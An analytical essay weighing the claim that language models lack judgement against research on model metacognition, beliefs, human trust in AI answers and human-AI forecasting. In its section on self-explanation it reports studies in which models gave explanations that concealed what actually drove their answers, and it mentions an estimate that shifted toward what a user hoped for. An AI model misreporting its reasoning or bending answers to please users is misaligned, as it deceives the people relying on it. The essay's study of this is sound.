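Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, describe a language model as a system that completes patterns in text and forms no beliefs about the world. They divide human judgement into seven stages, set a stage of the model's processing beside each, and find a "fault line" every time:

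| Difference | Human judgement | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Starts from perception and social experience | Starts from text |
| Parsing | Takes in a situation, with people and intentions | Cuts a string of characters into tokens |
| Experience | Uses memories, concepts and an intuitive grasp of objects and minds | Uses statistical associations |
| Motivation | Has emotions and goals that give it direction | Has no aims of its own |
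| Causality | Works with causes and with what might have happened instead | Relies on correlations in text |
| Metacognition | Monitors its own uncertainty and can suspend judgement | Has no such monitor and must always produce an output |
| Value | Reflects commitments, with consequences for being wrong | Predicts tokens and has nothing at stake |

They illustrate the problem of grounding with a transcript containing the words "say that again and see what happens". A model may treat this as neutral because it can't hear the tone of voice that makes it a threat. A human analyst can't hear the tone either, but has heard people make threats. For causality, they cite experiments in which models did much worse on unfamiliar or hypothetical causal relationships.

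Quattrociocchi and colleagues start their technical argument from the fact that a model generates text by drawing a series of tokens from probability distributions. They call this a random walk on a graph of tokens and argue that nothing in the walk directs it towards the truth. True and false sentences come from the same distribution, so a model that invents things is operating normally. Its answer is correct when the probabilities happen to match the facts, or when something outside the model constrains them. On this view, a larger model estimates the probabilities better but is still doing the same thing.

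This description leaves out how the model computes the probabilities, which is where any judgement would have to happen. A program that solved the problem of the detainee and the four tribes with Bayes' theorem, then gave the token "46" the highest probability, would also produce a walk on the graph. In *Beyond Epistemia*, a preprint written in reply, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) object that the picture of a walk between words obscures how each probability depends on the whole context and on many layers of processing. They add that even a perfect account of how a text was produced would not establish its value as knowledge.

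### What Epistemia means

Quattrociocchi and colleagues use the term Epistemia for the condition in which plausible language replaces checking. A search engine leaves the user to compare documents, whereas a chatbot returns one finished answer, so the user feels they know something without having weighed anything. They say Epistemia persists even when outputs are accurate and calibrated, because the harm they mean is the missing evaluation.

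No forecasting result could therefore refute the charge. But the minister also receives finished conclusions from analysts and seldom examines the evidence behind them. If the two cases differ, it must be because the analyst checked the evidence and nobody did so for the model's answer. The argument depends on both what happens inside the model and what people do with its answer.

Proponents of the Epistemia concept have not always located the problem in the same place. In *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, May 2026), Quattrociocchi calls it a flaw in how people interpret models. The 2025 paper calls it "an architectural phenomenon" and says it can't be reduced to people trusting machines too much. A flaw in interpretation should show up in experiments on readers, some of which the next section covers, but establishing a flaw in the architecture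 requires evidence about the models themselves.

### Rating the news

*The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (Loru, Nudo and colleagues, 2025) reports the main experiment behind the idea. Six models, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3, classified 2,286 English-language news sites as reliable or unreliable. They received the text of each home page but no definition of "reliable". The researchers compared the verdicts with those of NewsGuard, whose expert raters look at matters such as accuracy, corrections and openness about ownership.

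The models agreed with NewsGuard on 85 to 97% of the sites it considered unreliable. They agreed with it less often on reliable sites: Llama 4 Maverick called 35% of them unreliable, and GPT-4o mini 32%. The results were similar with a second set of expert ratings, from Media Bias/Fact Check. Agreement often exceeded 90% for sites with high or low credibility, but Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o mini called about three-quarters of the sites with middling credibility unreliable.

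The models also supplied keywords to explain their verdicts. "Misinformation" and "conspiracy" went with unreliable sites, and words for neutrality and transparency went with reliable ones. Among the sites that NewsGuard considered reliable, the models wrongly rated right-leaning ones as unreliable more often than others. Loru and colleagues think this is probably because extremist rhetoric and misinformation often appear together in the training text. That would lead the models to distrust a respectable conservative paper that shares some of the vocabulary.

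To compare models with people, the researchers built a chain of agents from one model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and gave the same procedure to 50 Italian speakers with no training in assessing credibility. Each participant chose five of six criteria and ranked them, then looked at a news site's home page and up to two articles, scored the site on each criterion, and said whether it was reliable. Everyone did this for six sites, and 27 sites in all had verdicts from both people and agents.

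Nearly all the people and agents ranked factual accuracy first. The agents also consistently ranked openness about ownership in their top three, which is closer to how professional fact-checkers work. People rarely chose openness about ownership and often ranked it last, giving more weight to manipulative language and professional writing.

The agents identified every site that NewsGuard considered unreliable but often misjudged the reliable ones. People's verdicts were not meaningfully related to NewsGuard's. The agents rejected 77% of the sites that people considered reliable, but largely agreed with people about the unreliable ones. That agreement is weak evidence of a shared standard, because a system that rejects most sites will also reject most of the sites on almost anyone's list of unreliable ones.

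In this comparison, people relied more on tone and style than the models did, which is awkward for the sceptics. Loru and colleagues themselves connect this with the human tendency to assume that fluent writing is true.

### What the ratings reveal about process

The participants and the agents ranked their criteria before they examined any site, so the rankings show which criteria they selected but not necessarily what led to their verdicts. Loru and colleagues suggest that people who put accuracy first were probably reasoning about content, while the models were drawing on associations between words, but the experiment measured neither process. People's verdicts agreed so little with the experts' that many participants may have been unable to judge accuracy in the time they had, regardless of how highly they ranked it.

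The models' keywords have a similar weakness. A model that has rated a site unreliable can produce "conspiracy" to explain the rating, whether or not that word on the page affected it.

A better test of process is to change the input and see how the verdicts change. The researchers did this once, giving the models only a site's web address without its home page. Gemini's F1 score, which measures agreement with the experts on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 to 0.78, and GPT-4o mini's fell from 0.79 to 0.77. The home page therefore contributed something to Gemini's verdicts but very little to GPT-4o mini's. Both models had presumably learned the reputations of many sites in training.

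Relying on a source's reputation can be reasonable judgement. In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi lists a source's history among the things people consider, and an analyst would discount a report from a known fabricator before reading it. But reputation can mislead if the site has changed hands since the model was trained, or if an honest source is wrong this time.

Some later descriptions of the experiment go further than the study. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus write in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that people often lowered their confidence or withheld firm judgement when the evidence was mixed, while models stayed confident. The study's main text reports no measure of confidence for either group, and people could answer its question about overall reliability only with Yes or No. The study also can't show how models differ from professional analysts, because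 it used 27 Italian sites, 50 untrained volunteers and agents built on one model.

The study supports the claim that models and people can favour different cues. Writers on Epistemia often combine this with two other claims, that models have no beliefs and that their outputs do not deserve trust. The claim about beliefs has to be tested by examining what goes on inside a model and how stable its answers are, and the claim about trust by measuring how often the outputs are right and whether anyone can tell when they are wrong.

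### Signals of knowing and not knowing

Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that models "lack metacognition entirely". In one of their more testable claims, they argue that when a model outputs "I'm not sure", it is producing a phrase rather than reporting an internal signal of confidence.

In the experiment by Mason and Anand, token probabilities helped distinguish what a model knows from what it invents, which they could not do if nothing inside the model separated the two. The classifiers that Liu and colleagues trained on activations could likewise distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones. Mason and Anand attribute the fault to the interface, because the model computes useful signals that a user who sees only text doesn't receive.

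A signal might exist without affecting the answer, so researchers have also tried changing it. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, broke the activations of Google's Gemma 2 models into simpler components. Some components became active when the model read the name of an athlete or film it could recall facts about, and others when it didn't recognise the name. Strengthening the "unknown" components could make the model refuse questions about famous names, and strengthening the "known" ones could make it invent facts about obscure names instead of declining to answer. At least some refusals therefore depend on an internal signal, contrary to what the sceptics claim.

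*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, and a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppresses that default. This can lead to errors. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he didn't write. Apparently, his name was familiar enough to suppress the default, but the model hadn't learned which papers he wrote.

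The signal is therefore closer to familiarity than to knowledge. An analyst could make the same mistake by feeling sure that they know a rebel commander's record because his name appears in every report.

Introspection is harder for a model, because it has to report on its own internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested this by adding the activation pattern for a concept, such as loudness, to a model and asking whether it noticed an inserted thought. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. But it almost never reported one when Lindsey had added nothing, so its reports had some basis in its internal state.

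Behavioural evidence supports the same conclusion. Moran and Whiting found little sign that models know their own strengths, yet GPT-5-mini avoided many mistakes by declining questions. A person who declines to judge also has to say or write something, so the fact that a model "must" produce text doesn't show that it can't withhold a judgement. These results contradict the word "entirely", but they are compatible with the weaker claim that a model's monitoring of itself is too unreliable for an analyst to depend on.

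### Do models have beliefs?

The answer depends partly on what counts as a belief. Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a belief is something its holder can test, defend and withdraw, and that a model cannot do this. Other researchers identify beliefs by what an internal state does. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four conditions: the state should be accurate reasonably often, cohere with the model's other states, work in the same way across topics, and affect what the model does.

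The best-known evidence that a model can represent more than word patterns comes from the board game Othello. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small model on lists of moves, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the model's activations, and when they edited those activations to change the position they represented, the model's predicted moves changed to match. This is hard to reconcile with the general claim that a system trained on sequences learns only which symbols tend to follow which. The result shows that such representations are possible, but Othello has only 64 squares and fixed rules, so it doesn't establish whether a chatbot represents a civil war in a comparable way when it assesses a ceasefire.

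Attempts to find beliefs about ordinary facts in language models have had mixed success. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested classifiers that other researchers had trained to detect whether a model represents a statement as true. Some failed on variations as simple as adding "not". Levinstein and Herrmann also reject the argument that a system trained to predict text can't have beliefs. They reason that keeping track of what is true may help the system predict text, much as evolution selected for reproduction and still produced animals with beliefs.

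Beliefs should also be stable. If a model believed that mergers raised hospital prices by 4%, its estimate should not have shrunk, as it did in Allen and Peterson's experiment, when the user hoped for no effect. The model may have had an estimate and reported a different one, or it may have had no settled estimate. People find coherence difficult too. The Americans who judged the 2020 election gave probabilities that were far from coherent, but we don't conclude that they had no beliefs about the election.

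Belief also has a stricter sense, in which believing something means committing oneself to it and having something to lose by being wrong. Current models don't have beliefs in this sense, and Cabitza and Colombo agree with the sceptics about that. More experiments on activations wouldn't change this, but they could show that a model has stable, usable representations of the facts, which is what an analyst asking about a ceasefire needs from it.

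### Can search and scoring supply contact with the world?

A model with a search tool can read this morning's report from the ceasefire line. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call search, tools and external memory "partial mitigations", which may reduce errors but, in their view, don't create understanding or accountability. These additions can even make Epistemia worse, because an answer with sources is more persuasive.

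Cabitza and Colombo reply that this verdict follows from an unfair comparison. It compares a model without the search systems, users and organisations around it to a person who has a body, colleagues, instruments and institutions. People misjudge causes, express unwarranted confidence and fail to suspend judgement, and much of their reliability comes from records, replication and hostile reviewers. The Canadian analysts fit this account, since their managers and colleagues reviewed the forecasts that scored so well.

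Their main example compares two ways a clinician might consult a model. In the first, the clinician asks a general chatbot. In the second, the same model works inside a system that retrieves passages from an accredited guideline, displays them separately from the model's summary and shows where sources conflict. The clinician must verify and sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second arrangement gives the model no more beliefs than the first, but it lets the claim be traced to evidence.

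This is a persuasive answer to the charge that nobody did the checking, provided that the clinician checks. If the clinician signs without reading, the arrangement offers little more than the chatbot did. Cabitza and Colombo make a philosophical argument and do not measure what clinicians do. They also warn that an answer can be factually correct but cut off from its evidence, for example when it presents a disputed interpretation as settled. They call this separation of text from the practices that could justify it "epistemic schizologia", and treat Epistemia as one of its consequences.

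Researchers can directly test whether a claim is grounded, meaning that it depends on evidence that could show it to be wrong. They can give a model a monitor's report of three violations and ask for the chance that the ceasefire lasts, then ask again with a report of no violations, changing nothing else. If the estimate stays the same, it didn't depend on the report. Lorenz and Fritz did something similar when they hid the names of systems and tasks from their panels, and the accuracy of the estimates collapsed. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also call for tests of whether a model's conclusions follow changes in causes, and whether they hold when a familiar correlation breaks down.

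Scored forecasts provide another kind of contact with the world. Whether a ceasefire holds doesn't depend on how plausible the forecast sounded. Developers can use such outcomes in recalibration or reinforcement learning, so that events change the system's later answers. But an ordinary chatbot learns nothing from a failed forecast unless someone records the failure and uses it.

Still, on short-term public questions, the best forecasting systems now roughly match professional forecasters, who have bodies, memories, goals and a grasp of causes. Either the seven differences don't matter much to accuracy on those questions, or the systems make up for them in other ways, such as reading more. The systems do depend on journalists, officials and traders who have had the direct contact with events that a model lacks. An analyst in a distant capital who has never seen the front line also depends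 on such people, but can telephone someone who has seen it.

### When different cues are a reason for distrust

A model that uses unfamiliar cues may still give good answers. Cabitza and Colombo point out that a telescope doesn't perceive and a statistical procedure doesn't understand its variables, yet both help to produce knowledge when people control how they use them. Tetlock's political experts knew a great deal about politics, but the better statistical models were more accurate. Using the same cues as humans doesn't guarantee good answers either, as the untrained volunteers in Rome showed.

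In Scientific American, Quattrociocchi asks readers to imagine a doctor who has never encountered a body and has learned from millions of patient reports how a diagnosis usually sounds. Most people would leave the surgery. But if this doctor's diagnoses had proved right as often as other doctors' over several years, that record would be a good reason to listen, at least for common complaints. Patients whose illness resembled nothing in the reports would still have good reason to see another doctor.

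How far a model can be trusted depends partly on the cues it uses, because a cue can stop matching the truth. In the news study, models rejected reliable right-leaning sites because the sites used vocabulary that often accompanies misinformation. An overall accuracy figure would not reveal this. A model that judges ceasefires partly by the tone of press coverage may do well until a government takes control of the press. An intelligence service that knows which cues a model uses knows where to look for failures, but it can learn how serious they are only from the model's results.

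For many recommendations there will never be a result to check. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, a 2026 paper, deals with this case. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) sets out four levels of tests that use only the model's behaviour. Suppose the minister asks whether to send monitors now or wait for a United Nations vote:

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeat the same prompt | Ask ten times and see whether the preference holds |
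| 1 | Reword the decision without changing it | Put waiting first and sending monitors second |
| 2 | Refine the context | Specify how many monitors are available |
| 3 | Extend the context | Ask about a neighbouring province in a similar position |

If the recommendation flips when the two options swap places, the minister should give it little weight, because the order of the options is no reason to prefer one. Failures at the later levels are harder to interpret, since a new detail may be a good reason to change the advice. Passing is weaker evidence than failing, because a model prejudiced in favour of monitors would recommend them every time, however the question was worded, and be consistently wrong.

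None of these tests requires a view on whether the model has beliefs. They would be just as useful for assessing a person's advice, but they are hard to run on an analyst, who would notice being asked the same question ten times.

### Do people know their own reasons?

The sceptics contrast a model's manufactured explanations with human reasons. Psychologists have doubted since the 1970s that people have reliable access to their own reasons. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by the quality of the stockings, and none mentioned position unprompted. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all said no.

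Models can also give explanations that don't match how they reached their answers. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) gave models worked examples in which the correct answer was always option A. The models then leaned towards A on new questions and wrote explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku found a more benign mismatch. To add 36 and 59, the model ran two calculations in parallel, one for the rough size of the sum and one for its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described the standard school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

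These findings weaken any argument based on comparing the reasons that people and models give, including the comparison of criteria in the news study. They don't show that the underlying processes are alike. People can sometimes report their reasoning accurately, especially when they have worked through a problem step by step and kept notes, which an intelligence service can require its analysts to do.

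A better way to find out what influenced a model's or an analyst's conclusion is to change one detail and see whether the conclusion changes. This is easier with a model. A researcher can give it the same file on the shelling a hundred times, with the suspected commander's name altered in half of them, and count how often the verdict changes. An analyst would recognise the file the second time, so the researcher would need two groups of analysts and would learn only what influenced them on average.

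## Do fluent answers distort people's trust and joint decisions?

People who read a model's explanations are only slightly better than chance at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Longer explanations make them more confident but no better at telling the difference. Phrases such as "I'm not sure" make readers more careful, but readers still accept many wrong answers. Whether a person and a model together do better than the model alone depends on what the person can add, and two recent studies reached opposite results.

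### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, such as a minister's belief that a model is usually right, while reliance is using the model's answer, such as putting it in a speech. A minister who distrusts the model may still rely on it an hour before a debate. Reliance is warranted when the answer is right. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance.

Simply raising or lowering people's trust in a model can't fix both overtrust and undertrust. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 past ceasefires. A minister who accepts every answer repeats 20 mistakes, and one who rejects every answer loses 80 correct ones. To do better, the minister needs some sign of which answers are right.

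People judge how much a human adviser knows by the way the adviser talks. Someone who explains a ceasefire's history at length and without hesitation has probably studied it, and an honest colleague slows down when unsure. But a language model can write an equally polished paragraph whether its answer is well founded or made up.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, suggest two reasons why a model's explanations may sound more confident than its token probabilities warrant. One is post-training on people's preferences, which may favour long, persuasive explanations. The other is that once a model has written an answer, the most probable continuation is text that supports it. Steyvers and colleagues also cite research on peer review in which people found longer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length added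 no information.

### How much readers overestimate a model

In a 2025 study in Nature Machine Intelligence, Steyvers and colleagues asked 301 Americans to read models' answers and explanations and estimate the chance that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 answers. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities and did not show it to the participants.

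| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Calibration error** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| **Discrimination (chance is 50%)** | | | |
| Model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Readers, ordinary explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
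| Readers, wording matched to the model's confidence | 69% | 65% | 69% |

With ordinary explanations, readers' confidence in the exam answers differed from the models' accuracy by 26 to 29 percentage points on average, mainly because readers were too confident. The gap was smaller for trivia, at 16.5 points, but readers were just as bad at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The choice of questions may have exaggerated some of this overconfidence, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger trivia sample right but only 63% of the questions that participants saw, so someone who knew its usual accuracy would have been too confident here. The choice of questions can't explain the poor discrimination, or the result for PaLM 2, which got 51% right on the full exam set and 50% on the selection.

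In a second experiment, the researchers varied how sure the explanations sounded and how long they were. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Readers were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But their discrimination was 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, so the extra text did not help them judge the answers.

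### Matching the words to the confidence

The last row of each half of the table shows the results when the wording matched the model's confidence. For these rows, Steyvers and colleagues reused ratings from the second experiment rather than running another one, and kept only those in which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, this meant "not sure" when the model's confidence was 65% or lower, "somewhat sure" up to 75%, and "sure" above that.

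They chose these cut-offs using the same ratings on which they measured the improvement, which inflates the result. But when they averaged over all the cut-offs they had tried for GPT-3.5, readers' calibration error was 0.203 and their discrimination was 65%, so a little over half of each improvement remained.

Matched wording did not improve readers' own answers to the exam questions, which they gave after reading the model's. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Matched wording helped readers recognise a doubtful answer, but they didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. An analyst who can check the files or call someone who knows should gain more from being warned that an answer is doubtful.

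### Does it help if a model says "I'm not sure"?

*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three of the four groups also saw answers presented as coming from a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023, and the researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

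For one group, half of the answers began with a first-person expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". For another, the doubt was impersonal, as in "It's not clear, but it seems...". The researchers added these phrases at random, so participants couldn't use them to tell which answers were wrong.

| | No AI | AI, no doubt | AI, impersonal doubt | AI, first-person doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
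| Same answer as the AI | 58.4% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 74.8% |
| Correct, all questions | 74.2% | 63.9% | 67.9% | 72.8% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 77.9% | 88.5% | 88.7% | 90.2% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 64.7% | 33.0% | 40.1% | 47.8% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects in the same direction, but these could be due to chance. Since the phrases were random, they must have worked by making people more careful in general. People who saw first-person doubt still relied too much on the AI, and did much worse on the questions it got wrong than people who had no AI.

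People also searched much less when they had the AI. In the group without it, 93% of answers drew on the person's own internet search, compared with 19% in the group that saw AI answers worded without any doubt. The group with the AI took longer, at 2.1 minutes per question against 1.6.

The AI in this experiment was wrong half the time, which is a harsh test. The last two rows allow a rough estimate of how accurate it would have to be to help. Without expressions of doubt, access to the AI added 10.6 percentage points when it was right and subtracted 31.7 when it was wrong, so the gains and losses would balance if it were right about 75% of the time. If it expressed doubt in the first person, they would balance at about 58%. These estimates assume that people would respond the same way to a more accurate AI, which the experiment did not test.

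Participants' ratings of how trustworthy the system was did not change significantly with the wording, but their willingness to use it fell from 3.25 to 2.91 on a five-point scale when it expressed doubt in the first person. Willingness did not fall with the impersonal version. One participant called the system "very non-committal in its answers so I didn't feel I could trust it". A developer who wants people to keep using the system may therefore prefer the wording that protects them less.

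Small changes in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on an answer in a simulated trivia task, depending on the phrase that introduced it:

| Phrase | Relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
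| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses for each phrase. The difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" could easily be noise, but the gap between 4% and 88% is too large for that. A model that writes "I'm sure" too often will therefore mislead many readers. The models in the earlier section on confidence were overconfident on average.

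### When a fact-check makes things worse

In the medical experiment, expressions of doubt made people less likely to accept a wrong answer, but they can also make people more likely to accept one. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half true and half false (*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, later published in PNAS). Some participants also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, while others saw fact-checks by people or none at all.

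ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers for the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers for the other 13.

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that participants believed minus the share of false ones. Human fact-checks raised discernment by 18 percentage points. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered it by 4.5 points, which could be due to chance, so the "decrease" in the paper's title comes from the results for particular headlines. Belief in the four true headlines that ChatGPT had called false fell by about 13 points, and belief in the two false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9 points.

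The increase may have occurred because people who thought a headline was probably false took "I don't know whether this happened" as a sign that it might be true. In the medical experiment, the system expressed doubt about an answer it had just given, which was a reason to believe that answer less. The effect of expressing doubt may therefore depend on what the reader already believed. But the headline results come from only six headlines and an old model.

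These findings also don't show that people reject a fact-check because a machine wrote it. The human fact-checks were presumably right far more often than ChatGPT's, and the researchers told participants when a fact-check came from ChatGPT but not when it came from a person. So the experiment can't separate the effect of the source from that of its accuracy.

Some participants could choose whether to open ChatGPT's fact-checks. Those who opened them were 29 points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labelled false. People may have opened the fact-checks for stories they already half believed, so this doesn't mean that the labels persuaded them the headlines were true.

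### Too much trust now, too little later?

The main problem in these experiments was overreliance. Kim and colleagues mention a well-known case from 2023, in which a lawyer put fake judicial opinions from ChatGPT into a legal brief. This single case shows that overreliance happens in real work, but not how often.

Trust might change with experience. Someone embarrassed by trusting a fluent but wrong answer may stop believing fluent answers, including correct ones. That would be reasonable if they can't tell good answers from bad, but it replaces overreliance with underreliance. People's lower willingness to use a system that expressed doubt could be an early sign of this. Single-session experiments can't show whether the effect would last, or whether people would learn when to check.

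Accurate signals of confidence might prevent both errors. Kim and colleagues cite a 2023 study of a music recommendation system in which accurate signals raised trust the most without encouraging overreliance, though some underreliance could remain. A bad song recommendation does little harm, so people may react differently when mistakes are more serious.

An intelligence service could test whether its own analysts are learning to tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones or only becoming more suspicious. It would record which answers they accepted and rejected, and later check a random sample of both. If they accept a smaller share of the wrong answers over several months but the same share of the right ones, they are learning to discriminate. A fall in both shares means they are only becoming more suspicious.

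### Do people forecast better with a model's help?

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) asked 991 people in November 2023 to make six forecasts. These were for figures at the end of December, such as the Dow Jones Transportation Average, the number of migrants reaching Europe across the Mediterranean that month, and the number of commercial flights in the air.

One group of participants used GPT-4 Turbo with instructions to act as a superforecaster. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and neglect base rates. The control group used an older, weaker model with instructions not to make forecasts. Compared with the control group, average error was 24% lower in the group with the superforecasting assistant and 28% lower in the group with the biased one. The difference between the two assistants could be due to chance.

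Surprisingly, the biased assistant helped. When the researchers asked it directly for forecasts, it overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the superforecasting version, and the number of AI papers by 322%. It probably helped because many people had no idea of the right order of magnitude for quantities such as the number of flights, and even a poor assistant could bring them closer. Some people's guesses were so extreme that the researchers had to change their planned treatment of outliers.

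One question, about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, also had a large effect on the comparison. The superforecasting assistant itself underestimated the answer by 49%. Without that question, the superforecasting assistant cut the average error by 41% and the biased one by 29%, a statistically significant difference. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data.

The experiment shows that people forecast better with a capable model than with a weak one. Before paying for both analysts and a model, an intelligence service would want to know whether the two together forecast better than the capable model alone, which the experiment doesn't show.

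*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) compared forecasts by people alone, models alone and people working with models. The 35 people who worked alone averaged 14.7 on a scaled Brier score, where lower is better. Four models working alone scored between 4.6 and 7.1. Working with a model did not help everyone.

Cognitive ability predicted accuracy among people working alone but not among those working with a model. The people who worked best with a model scored higher on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one may be wrong. They may have been better at recognising when to defer. But this correlation doesn't show that training people to be humbler would improve their forecasts.

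### When a pair does better than its best member

Suppose an analyst and a model each answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions about past ceasefires. The analyst gets 70 right and the model 80. How much they could gain by working together depends on whether they make the same mistakes:

| | Different mistakes | Same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 70 |
| Only the model right | 24 | 10 |
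| Only the analyst right | 14 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 20 |
| Score if they always follow the model | 80 | 80 |
| Score if they settle about 80% of disagreements correctly | 86 | 78 |
| Best possible score | 94 | 80 |

In the second column, the analyst never knows anything that the model doesn't, so listening to the analyst can only lower the score. In the first column, the model is right in 24 of the 38 disagreements. To beat the model, the pair must settle more than 24 of them correctly, or more than about 63%. Tossing a coin would settle 19 correctly and lower the score to 75.

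Confidence can help settle disagreements if it is informative on both sides. Suppose the analyst says No with 80% confidence and the model says Yes with 90%. If their evidence is independent and Yes and No were equally likely to begin with, multiplying their odds for Yes gives the combined odds. The model's odds are 9 to 1 and the analyst's are 1 to 4, so the combined odds are 9 to 4, or a 69% chance of Yes.

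If the model is right only 60% of the time when its stated confidence is 90%, its odds should have been 1.5 to 1. The combined odds would then be 1.5 to 4, a 27% chance of Yes, and the pair should have answered No. An overconfident model can therefore outweigh a well-calibrated analyst who has better evidence. Recalibrating the model's confidence before combining the two judgements would prevent this, if the correction fits the new questions.

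Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, tested this kind of combination on the task from the study, mentioned earlier, in which models outperformed experts at predicting neuroscience results. Each question showed two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real findings and one with altered findings, and the task was to pick the real one. They used 503 judgements by 171 experts on 100 of these questions, and three versions of Meta's Llama 2, all of which did better than the experts.

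The experts and the models did not interact. The researchers turned each judgement into a number that was positive for one abstract and negative for the other, and further from zero when confidence was higher. They then used logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to estimate how much weight to give each team member's judgement.

Adding human judgements improved every team, whether it had one, two or three models. The models' difficulties were more like each other's than like the experts', so a person contributed something to the team that another model didn't. When the researchers ignored confidence and counted only each member's choice of abstract, adding a person no longer reliably helped. In a separate task, identifying objects in distorted photographs, people improved the teams even without confidence weights.

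Yáñez and colleagues chose conditions that gave teamwork a good chance of helping. They left out the models that did best on the task, because people can add little to a far better partner, and used the set of questions on which the models' lead over experts was smaller. They acknowledge that better models may reduce the benefit. Their result shows only that a weaker partner can sometimes help a stronger one.

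### The venture tournament

People added nothing to the best model in a more recent contest. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, had models and people predict which of 30 American technology projects would raise the most money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. They collected the predictions over three days in autumn 2025 and published them before the results were known, so no model could have seen the answers.

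The models, managers and investors all worked from the same anonymous summaries of about 500 words, written by GPT-5. Each model compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order. Between them, 346 managers made the same comparisons, three each. Three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects on camera, without using any technology.

The main measure was the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings, where 1 is a perfect order and 0 is what random guessing would give on average:

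| Forecaster | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| Managers' combined ranking | 0.19 |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and the best investor combined | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 Mini combined | 0.77 |

Gemini put 79% of pairs in the right order. The best investor got 67% right according to the detailed results, though the paper's introduction and discussion give about 60%. Combining the investor's ranking with Gemini's lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.67. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which giving a person the final say can reintroduce human error when the model is already well ahead.

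The sample of thirty projects was small, and the difference between Gemini and the best investor was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063). The gain from adding GPT-5 Mini was not significant either. Only the models ranked a second set of 26 projects. Gemini and the GPT-5 models were again among the strongest, though their correlations were somewhat lower than in the first set.

The comparison also favours the model because Gemini was picked in hindsight as the best of about 20 models, and an investment firm could not have known in advance which would come first. Some of Gemini's lead was probably luck. The fair question for a firm is whether adding a person would improve on the model it would actually have chosen. Going by most common tests of ability, it could have chosen a Claude model, and the Claude models ranked near the bottom here.

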